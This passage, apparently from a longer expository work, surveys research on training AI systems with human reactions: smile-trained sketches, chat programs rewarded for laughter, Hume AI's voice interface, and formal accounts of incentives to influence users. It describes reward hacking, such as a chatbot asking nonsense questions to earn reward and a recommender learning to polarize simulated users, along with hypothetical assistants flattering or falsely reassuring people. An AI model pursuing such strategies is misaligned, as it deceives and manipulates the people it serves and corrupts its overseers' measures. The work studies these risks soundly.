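reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

A child with a valence of 20 and an engagement of 50 gave the robot a reward of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54.

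After each task in the game, the robot either acted out one of six moods, such as excitement, frustration or sleepiness, or did nothing. Its choice depended on the child's two scores, whether the child had just been using the tablet, and whether the last answer was right. These gave 24 possible situations with seven possible responses to each, so the robot had 168 values to learn. It began by mostly mirroring the child's mood. To find out what worked, it picked a response at random three-quarters of the time in the first session and a quarter of the time from the third session on.

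The researchers recruited 34 children, but their main results cover only 18. Seven of the others did not complete three sessions, and nine were still learning English and did not follow the spoken instructions. Half of the 18 played with a robot that learned, and half with one that kept its starting behavior. Between the first and last sessions, valence rose by 7 points among children with the learning robot and fell by 18 among the rest, a statistically significant difference. The 7-point rise is hardly larger than its standard error of 6, so the learning robot may only have kept the children from growing tired of the game.

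The reward did not depend on the children's Spanish. The children learned some words, especially those the game repeated most, but Gordon and colleagues did not report whether children who used the learning robot learned more. A robot with this reward would earn more by amusing a child, even if this interrupted the lesson.

The weights in the reward mattered here, as they did at Facebook. When the robot gave a long yawn, the children's valence went up and their engagement went down. Suppose a yawn raises valence by 10 points and lowers engagement by 10. With weights of 0.4 on valence and 0.6 on engagement, the reward changes by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so the robot learns to yawn less. If the researchers had swapped the weights, the reward would change by +2 and the robot would learn to yawn more.

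### Drawings trained on webcam smiles

An experiment with a drawing program came closer to Hibbard's two steps. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) argued in *Learning via social awareness* that AI systems should have a built-in motive to get positive reactions from people, as shown in their faces, body language and tone of voice. To test part of this idea, they trained a program to draw pictures that make people smile.

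The researchers started with Sketch RNN, a neural network trained on a large collection of human drawings. It compresses a sketch into a list of 128 numbers and can turn such a list back into pen strokes. It can therefore produce a new drawing of, say, a cat from a list of random numbers, though the drawing isn't always good.

The researchers first had to find out which expressions indicate that someone likes a drawing. In a pilot study, seven people rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces, and a network trained to detect facial expressions scored the recordings. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58), which showed as frowning, and sadness (−0.41).

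They then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches. Because some people's faces look happier than others' at rest, the program measured each expression against that person's own average. It stored the result together with the 128 numbers used to generate the sketch.

Two more networks learned from these records. The discriminator takes a list of 128 numbers and predicts how strongly people will react to the drawing. The generator takes a random list and changes it so that the discriminator predicts a better reaction, with a gate that controls how much of the original list is kept. Training adjusts the generator to minimize −log D, where D is the discriminator's prediction. If a change raises D from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, this quantity falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The generator learns entirely from these predictions rather than from real people's smiles, and the discriminator had only 63 to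 69 examples of each kind of drawing to base them on.

The retrained program's drawings were still better. In a blind test, 76 people viewed 536 sketches from the original and retrained programs in random order at home, while their own webcams recorded their faces. All the expressions shifted in the intended direction, but only the increase in amusement and the decrease in sadness were statistically significant. In another blind test, 79 people compared pairs of sketches. They preferred the retrained program's drawing 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. The second result matters more because it shows that a program trained only on faces also made drawings that people said they preferred, so smiles were a useful proxy for preference, at least for these drawings.

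Facial expressions were also a noisy signal. Jaques and colleagues noticed that people smiled at the idea of a machine that draws, and at their own faces in the webcam window. One participant smiled broadly at a scribble. They also cite earlier research in which people smiled when they were frustrated. The more sketches people had already seen, the sadder they looked and the less they seemed to concentrate, so a frown late in the series may not mean the same thing as an early one.

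A person who smiles at her own face does so whatever the drawing is, so the generator cannot exploit these smiles. It is harder to judge whether it exploited smiles with its cats, which it drew with larger, smiling faces and whiskers after retraining. People may simply like such cats, and the preference test suggests that they liked the new drawings in general. But people also tend to smile back at a smile, so a generator trained on smiles would gain from drawing smiling faces even if the drawings were no better. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The machine in Yudkowsky's story also made smiley faces, but this generator made them for people to look at, and most people were pleased with the results.

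Jaques and colleagues also wrote that an agent motivated by expressed satisfaction "will be less likely to take actions against human interest". Hibbard had held much the same view until he withdrew it in 2012, but their paper does not cite him. The claim has some merit, because a program that detects frowns can stop doing what causes them. However, the experiment does not test it, because a sketching program can do little harm beyond showing someone a bad drawing.

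### Chat programs rewarded for laughter and cheerful replies

A program that talks has more ways to affect people. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chat programs on the reactions in users' messages. The programs earned reward when users wrote in a positive tone, wrote more, kept the conversation going, or laughed, which the researchers measured by counting each "ha". They also earned reward for asking questions, which is part of listening well, and for replies close in meaning to what the user had written.

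The reward for questions was easy to exploit because a program can earn it without any response from the user. A version trained only to maximize reward asked a question every turn and made every message 30 words long, the maximum allowed. Many of the questions made no sense, such as "where did you say to me?" Jaques and colleagues had anticipated this weakness.

Their remedy was a penalty for straying from ordinary language. The researchers already had a language model that had learned from film dialogue and online conversations. They trained the new programs to maximize

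expected reward / c − D(q, p)

q stands for the new program's probabilities for what to say next, and p for the original model's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p, and c sets how much the reward counts against this penalty. The penalty is the average of the logarithm of q/p over the words the new program uses. If the original model would say "you" with a probability of 0.1 and the new program says it with a probability of 0.9, each use is penalized by log 9, or about 2.2. The program will still say it that often if the reward is large enough, but nonsense is heavily penalized because the original model would hardly ever produce it.

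Programs with this penalty wrote sensible English and became cheerful, polite and supportive. One told a user, "i'm so happy that you're not alone". Users responded more warmly, but they laughed extremely rarely, and only when talking to these programs. Some of the users' warmth was probably politeness, since people usually say thank you for a kind remark, even in a dull conversation.

The researchers also asked 90 paid online workers to rate the programs. The program that got the strongest reactions in its best conversations did not get the highest ratings, and the paper concludes that these rewards are "not a perfect proxy" for people's judgment of quality. The trained programs got better reactions than the original language model, but not better ratings.

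A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), found a larger gap. Its programs learned from about 45,000 exchanges, roughly three times as many as before. The researchers considered 30 possible rewards and kept those that were higher for replies users had voted up. Another 80 people then talked with the programs and rated their quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy on seven-point scales. The reaction score in the table combines measures of how users responded, relative to the average.

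| Program | Reaction score | Total rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | −0.04 | 16.03 |
| Trained on rewards, no penalty | 0.01 | 8.70 |
| Trained on rewards with penalty, version Q | 0.10 | 12.18 |
| Trained on rewards with penalty, version Ψ | 0.25 | 11.30 |

Version Ψ got the best reactions, yet people rated it almost five points below the original model. The trained programs repeated themselves much more. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the programs had settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the recorded data. A kind remark apparently keeps getting warm answers often enough to be worth repeating, but the person finds the conversation monotonous. The result clearly shows reactions improving while people's judgment of the system fell, though it is at most mild manipulation.

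### Reactions as a reward and reactions as evidence

People also behave differently when they believe that their faces count. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train a program to play a version of the video game Mario. The visitors pressed keys to reward or punish the program. The researchers told some of them that their facial expressions would also count as feedback, but only the key presses affected the program. The visitors who believed that their faces counted exaggerated their expressions, which made it easier for a neural network to predict from their faces which keys they were pressing. Exaggerated expressions are useful for teaching a program but less useful for measuring how people feel, because people make them deliberately.

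Li and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Knox and others that designers of such rewards should consider. Knox's team made the program play worse whenever trainers gave less feedback, and the trainers responded by giving more. The program had not learned to do this, but it would have had an incentive to if its reward had been the amount of attention it received.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) reports that human teachers give less feedback as they get bored or tired, and that they give more praise than punishment. The drop in feedback would strengthen a robot's incentive to manipulate people's reactions. Because praise is more frequent, a robot that treats it as an exact measure of its performance will also overestimate how well it is doing.

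One alternative is to treat an expression as evidence about what the person wants, without making it part of the system's goal. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried this with a simulated taxi in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people watched it drive, knowing only that the researchers were recording their reactions. Their pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care. The researchers then trained a neural network to infer from their faces how many points the taxi had just gained or lost.

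Inferring the objects' values from people's faces was hard. Six of the researchers tried it, watching the faces next to a version of the game in which colored shapes hid what each object was. Only one of them ranked the three kinds of object by value significantly better than chance. The network still learned something from the faces, and its estimates helped a taxi drive better while a person watched.

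Treating people's reactions as evidence of what they value, rather than as the reward itself, helps only if the system has a good model of what causes those reactions. Suppose a taxi has a silly horn that makes people laugh. If the taxi is rewarded for smiles, it will honk all day. If it instead uses smiles to estimate the value of picking up passengers, it gains nothing from honking, as long as its model attributes the laughter to the horn. Otherwise, it may mistakenly infer that people value honking and honk all day.

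### Why these systems could not manipulate much

None of these experiments produced anything like Hibbard's novelist, and none could have, because the systems were short of both the means to change a person and rewards that counted the results of the change.

| System | What it could choose | What it learned from | Contact with each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tutor | one of seven responses | one child's live reactions | up to seven sessions of several minutes |
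| Sketching program | a drawing | 334 sketches shown to 28 people | a glance at each drawing |
| 2019 chat programs | replies of up to 30 words | 14,232 recorded exchanges | one conversation |

The researchers trained the sketching program once and then tested it. Its drawings could not refer to each other or build on an earlier reaction, so the program could not take advantage of a person who had become easier to amuse.

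The chat programs could choose from far more options, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and their reward covered a whole conversation, not just the next reply. However, they learned from a fixed set of recordings, so a program could not try a guilt trip on someone, see that it worked and refine it. The researchers chose this arrangement partly so that they could test each program for safety before it talked to anyone. The programs also had no memory beyond the current conversation, so they could not benefit in later conversations from having made a user lonelier.

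The robot tutor is the exception, because it kept learning from the same child for two months. It could also change the child's mood, and children became noticeably less happy after it acted sad. If there had been a way to make a child more excitable in later sessions, the robot might eventually have found it. But its behavior was still changing after seven short sessions, and with seven responses it had little chance of finding anything subtle.

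A voice assistant that talks to the same people every day, remembers them, and learns from how they sound would have far more information about how each of them reacts.

### Hume AI's voice interface

In March 2024, the New York company Hume AI released the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), which was supposed to do at least part of this. EVI lets other companies add spoken conversation to their products. It transcribes what a person says, has a language model write an answer, and speaks the answer aloud. It uses the person's tone of voice to determine when they have finished speaking and how it should sound in reply.

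Hume AI trained its emotion recognizers in roughly the way Hibbard suggested in 2004. The company told VentureBeat that people rated the intensity of the emotions in recorded expressions, and that it trained its models on those ratings.

Hume AI's launch announcement for EVI said that it "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". The company's home page at the time, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, told developers to "Optimize for happiness". Biometric Update, citing the company's release, reported that EVI's responses were optimized for user satisfaction over time. Taken literally, this is close to Hibbard's 2001 proposal, and "over time" suggests the long horizon he wanted.

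It is much less clear how the training worked. According to The Decoder, the demonstration version used Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Haiku for its text. If another company's model chose the words, users' reactions to EVI may have shaped its voice and timing more than what it said. A later profile by the investment firm Contrary Research calls Hume AI's method "reinforcement learning from human expression" and describes it as adjusting the output toward the qualities people prefer in a voice. This is a much more modest aim than training for happiness. These descriptions do not specify which reactions counted as happiness, whether the reward covered one reply or many conversations, or whether ordinary callers' reactions changed the model after its release.

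### The case for training on expressions

Alan Cowen, the company's co-founder and chief executive at the launch, argued that other AI systems follow "superficial human ratings and instructions", which contain many errors and give a system no new ideas about how to make people happy. He wanted systems to learn directly from "proxies of human happiness" and to keep learning from everyone they talked to. Union Square Ventures (2023), an investor in the company, contrasted this approach with social media and asked whether algorithms could pursue happiness and satisfaction instead of engagement.

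A happiness recognizer would give anger a low score, which is a good argument for rewarding recognized happiness rather than engagement. Facebook might have noticed its problem with the angry-face reaction much sooner if it had checked whether people sounded pleased.

The argument against ratings is weaker. Expressions are more plentiful than ratings. Users of Jaques's chat programs rarely voted, even though the researchers had asked them to, but almost every message they wrote had some tone. In the 2019 experiment, a program trained on users' sentiment got a total rating of 15.40, while one trained on votes got 13.00. In the larger 2020 study, the two programs did about equally well, with 14.40 for sentiment and 14.53 for votes, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither matched the original language model's 16.03.

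Cowen's word "proxies" also suggests the remaining difficulty, which is that a system can manipulate people into smiling as well as into clicking. A system that updates with every conversation would also face Hibbard's problem, because it would be learning what people like from people it had already influenced.

Hume AI has published a summary of its ethical guidelines against misuse, which come from the Hume Initiative, a nonprofit it supports. They include a principle of "emotional primacy", under which AI should be prevented from treating human emotion as a means to an end. The principle seems to be aimed at businesses that would read customers' feelings in order to sell more. It is less useful against the error of 2012, because Hibbard's machine pursued happiness as an end in itself. Other principles help more, especially that AI should serve the well-being of the people whose emotions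 it reads, and that those people should give informed consent. But even a user who consents to an assistant listening to their tone of voice would find it hard to consent to the assistant gradually changing them in ways nobody has foreseen.

### Responding to a feeling and training on it

A system can detect a reaction without optimizing for it. A Tech Brew reporter (2025) tried EVI, which displayed labels such as "confusion" and "relief" as it listened, then adjusted its replies. The reporter found it more expressive than the average chatbot, at times almost exhaustingly so. This kind of response doesn't require a reward. An assistant can detect that a caller is confused and explain again more slowly, without being updated if the caller remains confused.

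Training a system on people's reactions is different from having it respond to them. Suppose a man calls his bank's assistant to ask whether he will get a mortgage, and he probably won't. If the assistant tells him so, a recognizer scores his tone at 3. If it reassures him, he sounds delighted and the score is 8. An assistant that only responds to feelings might tell him the truth and soften its voice when it hears his disappointment, but one trained on the score of each call will learn to reassure him instead.

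Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may correct this. When he calls again a month later, he scores 6 if the assistant was honest with him. If it reassured him and the bank then refused him, he is furious and scores −4. Over both calls, honesty earns 9 and reassurance 4. But if he blames the bank's managers and still likes the assistant for encouraging him, his second call might score 5. Reassurance then earns 13 and is again the better policy. Counting satisfaction over time therefore protects people only from lies they discover and trace back to the assistant.

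A system can also do harm by responding to people's expressions without being trained on them. An assistant rewarded for sales can listen for hesitation in a customer's voice and then mention that the offer ends tonight. It uses the customer's feelings only to work out what will make them buy, which the principle of emotional primacy forbids.

In a middle case, the software never trains on reactions, but the people who run it use reactions to adjust it. By July 2025, Hume AI was offering EVI's business customers transcripts, expression measurements, satisfaction metrics and a memory that carried over between conversations. A business could try several sets of instructions for its assistant and keep the one with the most satisfied callers, as Facebook did with its ranking weights. The memory would give that assistant the lasting contact with users that the experimental systems lacked. Hume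 AI seems to have been aware of the risk. In an article about its work with Anthropic's models, the company says it encourages customers to look at users' well-being and at how conversations affect them over time, in addition to satisfaction. That is sensible advice, though well-being is much harder to measure than a pleased tone of voice.

Software that detects emotion is now available outside specialist companies. *Empathic Insight Voice Small*, a free collection of more than 54 small models, scores speech recordings for 40 emotions as well as other qualities. Its intended users include developers of voice assistants. Listeners usually can't tell whether an assistant only responds to such scores or also trains on them, since both kinds may answer a worried caller in the same soothing voice.

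Hume AI has moved toward measurement. Contrary Research's profile, which describes the company as of January 2026, called EVI Hume AI's flagship speech product. By that April, Hume AI's home page was promoting a tool that answers questions about audio recordings and a service for evaluating other companies' voice models. In July the company described itself as building the "data and evaluation layer" for emotionally intelligent voice AI. Its evaluation service puts a voice model through automated conversations, uses trained human raters to score it, and compares successive versions. In the home page's example, a new version scores 0.12 higher overall but 0.03 lower on clarity, so a developer who goes by the overall score would release it despite the drop in clarity.

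## Formal accounts of when a system gains by influencing reactions

A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version of a voice model may never learn whether it scored higher by giving clearer answers or by putting callers in a mood in which any answer pleases them. Since about 2019, researchers have developed ways to tell from a system's design whether influencing people could raise its reward. They have also built simulated users to test whether learning systems discover such influence on their own.

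### Reading an incentive from a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows the choices a system can make, what it is rewarded for, and the causal links between them. Influence diagrams began as an aid for human decision-makers. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues used them to predict how a machine-learning system would behave if it were trained to maximize a given reward.

Suppose people show their short stories to an assistant, which comments on them, and a camera watches each writer's face. The diagram has four items: the assistant's reply, the user's state (here, her mood), the user's smile, and the reward. Arrows connect them in two chains:

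reply → state → smile → reward

reply → smile → reward

The upper chain exists because compliments cheer people up, and cheerful people smile more easily. The lower chain exists because she also smiles at a reply she finds useful, whatever her mood.

The assistant has an instrumental control incentive over the user's state if influencing that state is a means to a higher reward. Everitt and colleagues define this with a thought experiment. Take the reply that earns the most, but suppose that the user's state is what it would have been after some other reply. If the expected reward changes, the state matters as a means, and the incentive exists. In symbols, with S for the state and r′ for the other reply:

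expected reward when S is as it would be after r′ ≠ expected reward

The definition requires this to hold for every optimal way of choosing replies. Some invented chances of a smile show how it works:

| Reply | Ordinary mood | Flattered mood |
|---|---|---|
| Honest comments | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gushing praise | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Honest comments leave the writer in her ordinary mood and have a 0.6 chance of earning a smile. Gushing praise puts her in a flattered mood and raises the chance to 0.7, so it is the best reply. If the assistant praised her but her mood stayed as it would have been after honest comments, the chance would fall to 0.4. The praise therefore earns its reward by changing her mood, and the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over her mood.

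Everitt and colleagues also proved that the arrows alone can rule out such an incentive. A system can have an instrumental control incentive over an item only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that item to the reward. Sunny weather might make the writer smile more, but no arrow runs from the reply to the weather. A long reply might make her miss her bus, but if the camera has stopped recording by then, no arrow runs from the missed bus to the reward. The assistant therefore has no such incentive over the weather or the missed bus, although it may still make her miss the bus as a side effect.

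The assistant's reply affects the person's smile, which affects the reward, so the assistant also has an incentive to influence the smile. Designers want this incentive as long as the assistant earns smiles by giving useful comments. The problem is that the reply can also produce a smile by changing the person's mood.

A chain shows only that an incentive is possible. If the writer smiled equally often in both moods, the arrows could stay the same, but the assistant would gain nothing by flattering her. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. And the designer has to know what affects what before drawing the arrows, which is easy for a camera wired to a reward but difficult for a person's beliefs, moods and tastes. Still, a designer who finds no chain through the user's state can rule out this incentive without measuring anything.

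### Removing credit for influence on the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training a system only on the part of its effect that does not pass through "delicate" state. A state is delicate if it is hard to say which values of it are good and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. The system can still affect the user's delicate state, but the training objective leaves out whatever results from that change. This removes the need for a formula that ranks political beliefs, which nobody should have to write.

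The calculation compares each possible action with a default action. It sets the delicate state to the value it would have had after the default, and lets the action affect everything else as usual. If honest comments are the assistant's default, the writer's mood stays ordinary in the calculation. Honest comments then score 0.6 and gushing praise scores 0.4, so the assistant gives honest comments, even though praise would actually have produced more smiles, at 0.7.

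Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot can push them into a river. A standard learner pushes the person in and collects the 10 points. A learner with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person stayed on the path, in which case the short route would earn nothing, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route, because it still responds to the actual state.

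Here a large penalty for barging would have worked as well. The method is meant for cases where designers cannot say which changes to penalize.

The designers also have to estimate what the delicate state would have been without the system's influence. If they can simulate the situation, they can run it with the system acting in a trusted default way. If not, they can estimate how the state usually develops on its own, or hold it at its starting value. Everitt and colleagues had already suggested a version of this last approach for recommending posts, in which the system is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts rather than the clicks it actually gets. The model has to predict what the original user would click, because if it is trained on people whom earlier posts have already changed, the reward will again depend on the system's influence. Hibbard's 2012 repair,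 which judges futures by people's present values, resembles this approach.

Holding the state fixed can prevent a system from adapting to changes it did not cause. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on her own. A recommender that relies on an old model of her tastes would keep showing her very little political content.

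Path-specific objectives also require the right diagram and some way to observe the delicate state. In general, experiments cannot determine these effects over more than one step, so designers have to simulate them or make further assumptions. They also have to decide what to protect. In the hotel, guests press the green button out of embarrassment, although their satisfaction has not changed. If the owners treated satisfaction as delicate but forgot about embarrassment, the receptionist would still earn her bonus.

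Another difficulty arises when the system is meant to change how people feel. Hibbard wanted his machine to make people happy, but if its designers treated happiness as delicate, the machine would get no credit for increasing it. They would have to protect the standards by which people judge their lives while still rewarding improvements by those standards. For the novelist, they would protect his ambition and give the machine credit for his pleasure in a finished book. Separating his ambition from his pleasure is much harder in practice than drawing them as two items in a diagram.

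The method also removes only the incentive to influence people, so influence can still occur as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third requirement, stability, which means that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs may be stable in this way, since people face pressure from many directions and usually keep their views. But if the posts a person finds most interesting also radicalize him, a recommender that selects posts only for interest will radicalize him even though it gains nothing by doing so.

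### The effect of the horizon

Designers can also remove the incentive to shape a user's mood for later reward by not counting that later reward. Suppose honest replies earn an assistant 0.6 in each of two weeks. A tactic that makes the user more dependent on its encouragement earns 0.5 in the first week, because she finds it slightly annoying, but 0.8 in the second. The tactic earns more over both weeks, 1.3 against 1.2, but honest replies earn more if only the first week counts.

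| What counts | Honest replies | Tactic | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week only | 0.6 | 0.5 | Honest replies |
| Both weeks | 1.2 | 1.3 | Tactic |

If the second week counts γ times as much as the first, the tactic earns more total reward when 0.5 + 0.8γ is more than 0.6 + 0.6γ, which happens when γ is more than 0.5. In the diagram, the tactic affects the user's state in the second week, which affects her smiles and the reward in that week. With one-week credit, this path leads to no reward that counts.

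A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile when it sacrifices more reward at first. If the effect lasts, the tactic would earn more than honesty over five weeks even if it earned nothing in the first, because four weeks at 0.8 come to 3.2 and five weeks of honesty come to 3.0. But a longer horizon can also remove the incentive to manipulate. Suppose the user realizes in the third week what the assistant has been doing, and the reward drops to 0.3. The tactic then earns 1.6 over three weeks, while honesty earns 1.8. In this case the two-week horizon is the worst choice, because it includes the tactic's benefit but ends before the user reacts to the discovery.

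A short horizon does not help when the system reads the smile just after the influence. In the earlier example, the assistant's praise changes the writer's mood while she reads, and the camera records her smile a moment later. Praise earns 0.7 and honesty earns 0.6, so the assistant would still gain by flattering her if the horizon were shortened from a year to a single reply. A shorter horizon removes this incentive only if the influence takes effect after the last reaction that counts.

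Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that such one-step incentives may partly explain the spread of clickbait and angry posts. A ranking system may learn that sensational wording gets clicks and promote it, with no plan for the user's future. They add that platforms originally considered longer-term measures partly to reduce clickbait. Such measures would penalize a headline that disappoints readers, but they would also reward slow changes in the readers themselves, which are harder to detect.

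### Incentives that the training set-up reveals

A designer who sets the discount factor γ to zero may still end up with a system that sacrifices present reward for future reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this with very small learning problems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a system changes the data it will later receive, as a recommender does when it changes its users. They call an incentive present if some behavior would improve performance, revealed if the learner would come to behave that way given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner does behave that way.

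In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Each round, it either defects or cooperates, and its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore defect every time. Cooperating is harmless in this game, but like the mood-shaping tactic, it gives up a small reward now for a larger one later.

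Ordinary learners with γ set to zero defected, as Krueger and colleagues intended. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning systems in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth at regular intervals. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although their own learning rule still ignored the future. The copying step compared learners after several rounds, when their earlier moves had already affected their results, and the cooperators had done better.

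The researchers found the same effect with another method in the outer loop, so it does not depend on population-based training. They also found a cause of cooperation that does not involve a longer view. A learner that repeats its actions tends to cooperate after having cooperated, when rewards are higher anyway, so cooperation looks better in its records than it is. For this reason, a learner with γ at zero and no outer loop kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

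These results strengthen the earlier worry about Facebook. Its ranking scored posts mostly by immediate responses, but the company chose between versions of the ranking partly by how many people came back. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning may favor long-term manipulation even if the system is trained on short-term measures. A designer who wants a system with a short horizon has to consider everything that selects among its versions, including the people who decide which one to release.

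Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners among copies of the environment. Each learner's investment then benefits the next one to arrive, so it has little reason to invest. In the small tests, rotation reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, though in some settings up to a fifth of the moves were still cooperative.

It did not work in a simulation of a news recommender, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and narrowed the range of people who used the service. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. This suggests that weak learners could not learn to exploit the incentive,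 and that a test on a weak system may miss behavior that appears once the system improves.

Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by being useful. Interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and the calculation added less than 15% to the training time. Some drift remained because the simulated users' interests aren't stable. These users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them a little, and accurate ones changed them more by repeatedly showing them the same topics.

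### Recommenders that learned to change simulated users

In those simulations, interests would have shifted somewhat whatever the recommender did. Kasirzadeh and Evans looked for something closer to a strategy, which they call user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not change people. This test distinguishes a recommender that changes people by accident from one whose behavior depends on being able to change them.

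Their recommender showed each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. Each user's chance of clicking depended on the source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with chances of 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the other two. The researchers also gave the users a weakness based on studies of polarization. Seeing an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 0.75.

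Exploiting this weakness can gain the recommender many more clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would earn about 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user if her chance of clicking never changed. Suppose instead that the recommender first shows her eight right-wing articles, and that these are enough to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to the maximum of 0.75. The expected total for 30 articles is then 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

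The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. It learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. It first showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the user's views. Then it showed mostly right-wing articles, although few of these users clicked on them. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles to a user who had become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave centrists what they already liked because it could not gain by polarizing them. It used the same strategy on types of user it had not encountered in training.

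Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude recommender that chooses at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to the source with the best record so far. It earned about as much reward as the trained recommender, so manipulation was not necessary for a good result here, even though training repeatedly produced it. The crude recommender would also have polarized some users by showing them opposing articles at random, but not as part of a strategy.

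Real users have many interests, and events outside the feed change them as well. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied how a company might anticipate such changes before releasing a new recommender. They trained a neural network to predict, from records of what users had seen and chosen, how their preferences would develop under a different recommender.

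The predictions had to be tested on simulated users, since nobody can check them against a real person's exact preferences. These users' tastes were represented as directions on a circle, and all of them started near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes pointed in certain other directions chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender with a long horizon shifted users' tastes strongly toward one of these regions, while a short-sighted one shifted them the same way, but less.

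The researchers then changed the reward. The recommender still earned credit for engagement based on users' current tastes, but it also earned credit for choices that would have suited their original tastes, and for choices that would have suited the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Those last tastes are a rough stand-in for how people would change without a recommender. The table gives the average totals, and each row shows the same recommendations scored by different tastes.

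| Tastes used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long horizon | Long horizon, changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Published total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender performed best when judged by users' tastes at the time, but its choices had no value when judged by their original tastes. Selecting a recommender by engagement alone would therefore have favored the version that had changed people most.

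The changed reward gives the highest total, as expected, because that recommender learned to maximize the total. The drop in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28 (about 30%), is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement probably would not. A recommender trained entirely on the predicted users, without access to their true preferences, still reached a total of 15.52. This is encouraging because a company would also have to work from predictions.

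These simulations show that ordinary learning methods find and use a way of changing users when one exists and increases their reward, even though nobody programmed them to look for it. They don't measure how easily recommendations change real people, because the researchers built the influence into the simulated users in every experiment. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which a learner would act on its incentive.

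### Rewards that change with the person

In the last table, the long-horizon recommender is the best of the three by users' tastes at the time, and the worst by either of the other two sets of tastes. The verdict on it therefore depends on which tastes count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides a general framework for this problem. The usual mathematical model of a learning system, the Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next, and one fixed reward function. The paper adds Θ, a set of possible preferences. A person has preferences θ from this set, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The probability of what happens next becomes

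T(next situation, next θ | present situation, present θ, action)

so an action can change the person's preferences as well as her situation. The same event may then have two values, because R_θ and R_θ′ can score it differently. The paper argues that existing methods of aligning AI systems with people's wishes may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

An invented example shows why it is hard to choose an objective. A music service can let a listener stay with pop, lead her to love jazz, or wear down her taste until advertising jingles delight her. She now rates a future with pop at 0.6, and futures with jazz or jingles at 0.4 each. If the service converts her to either jazz or jingles, she will later rate that future at 0.9.

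As with the novelist, scoring by her later tastes rewards the service for converting her, while scoring by her present tastes makes it leave her with pop. Requiring her approval both before and after the change also leaves her with pop, because she now objects to switching to either jazz or jingles. Most people would say that jazz may enrich her life and that jingles would not. But both futures have the same ratings, 0.4 before and 0.9 after, so no rule that uses only these ratings can allow one and forbid the other.

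A designer therefore needs other information, such as how the change happened, whether the listener knew about it, and how it affected the rest of her life.

### When influence counts as manipulation

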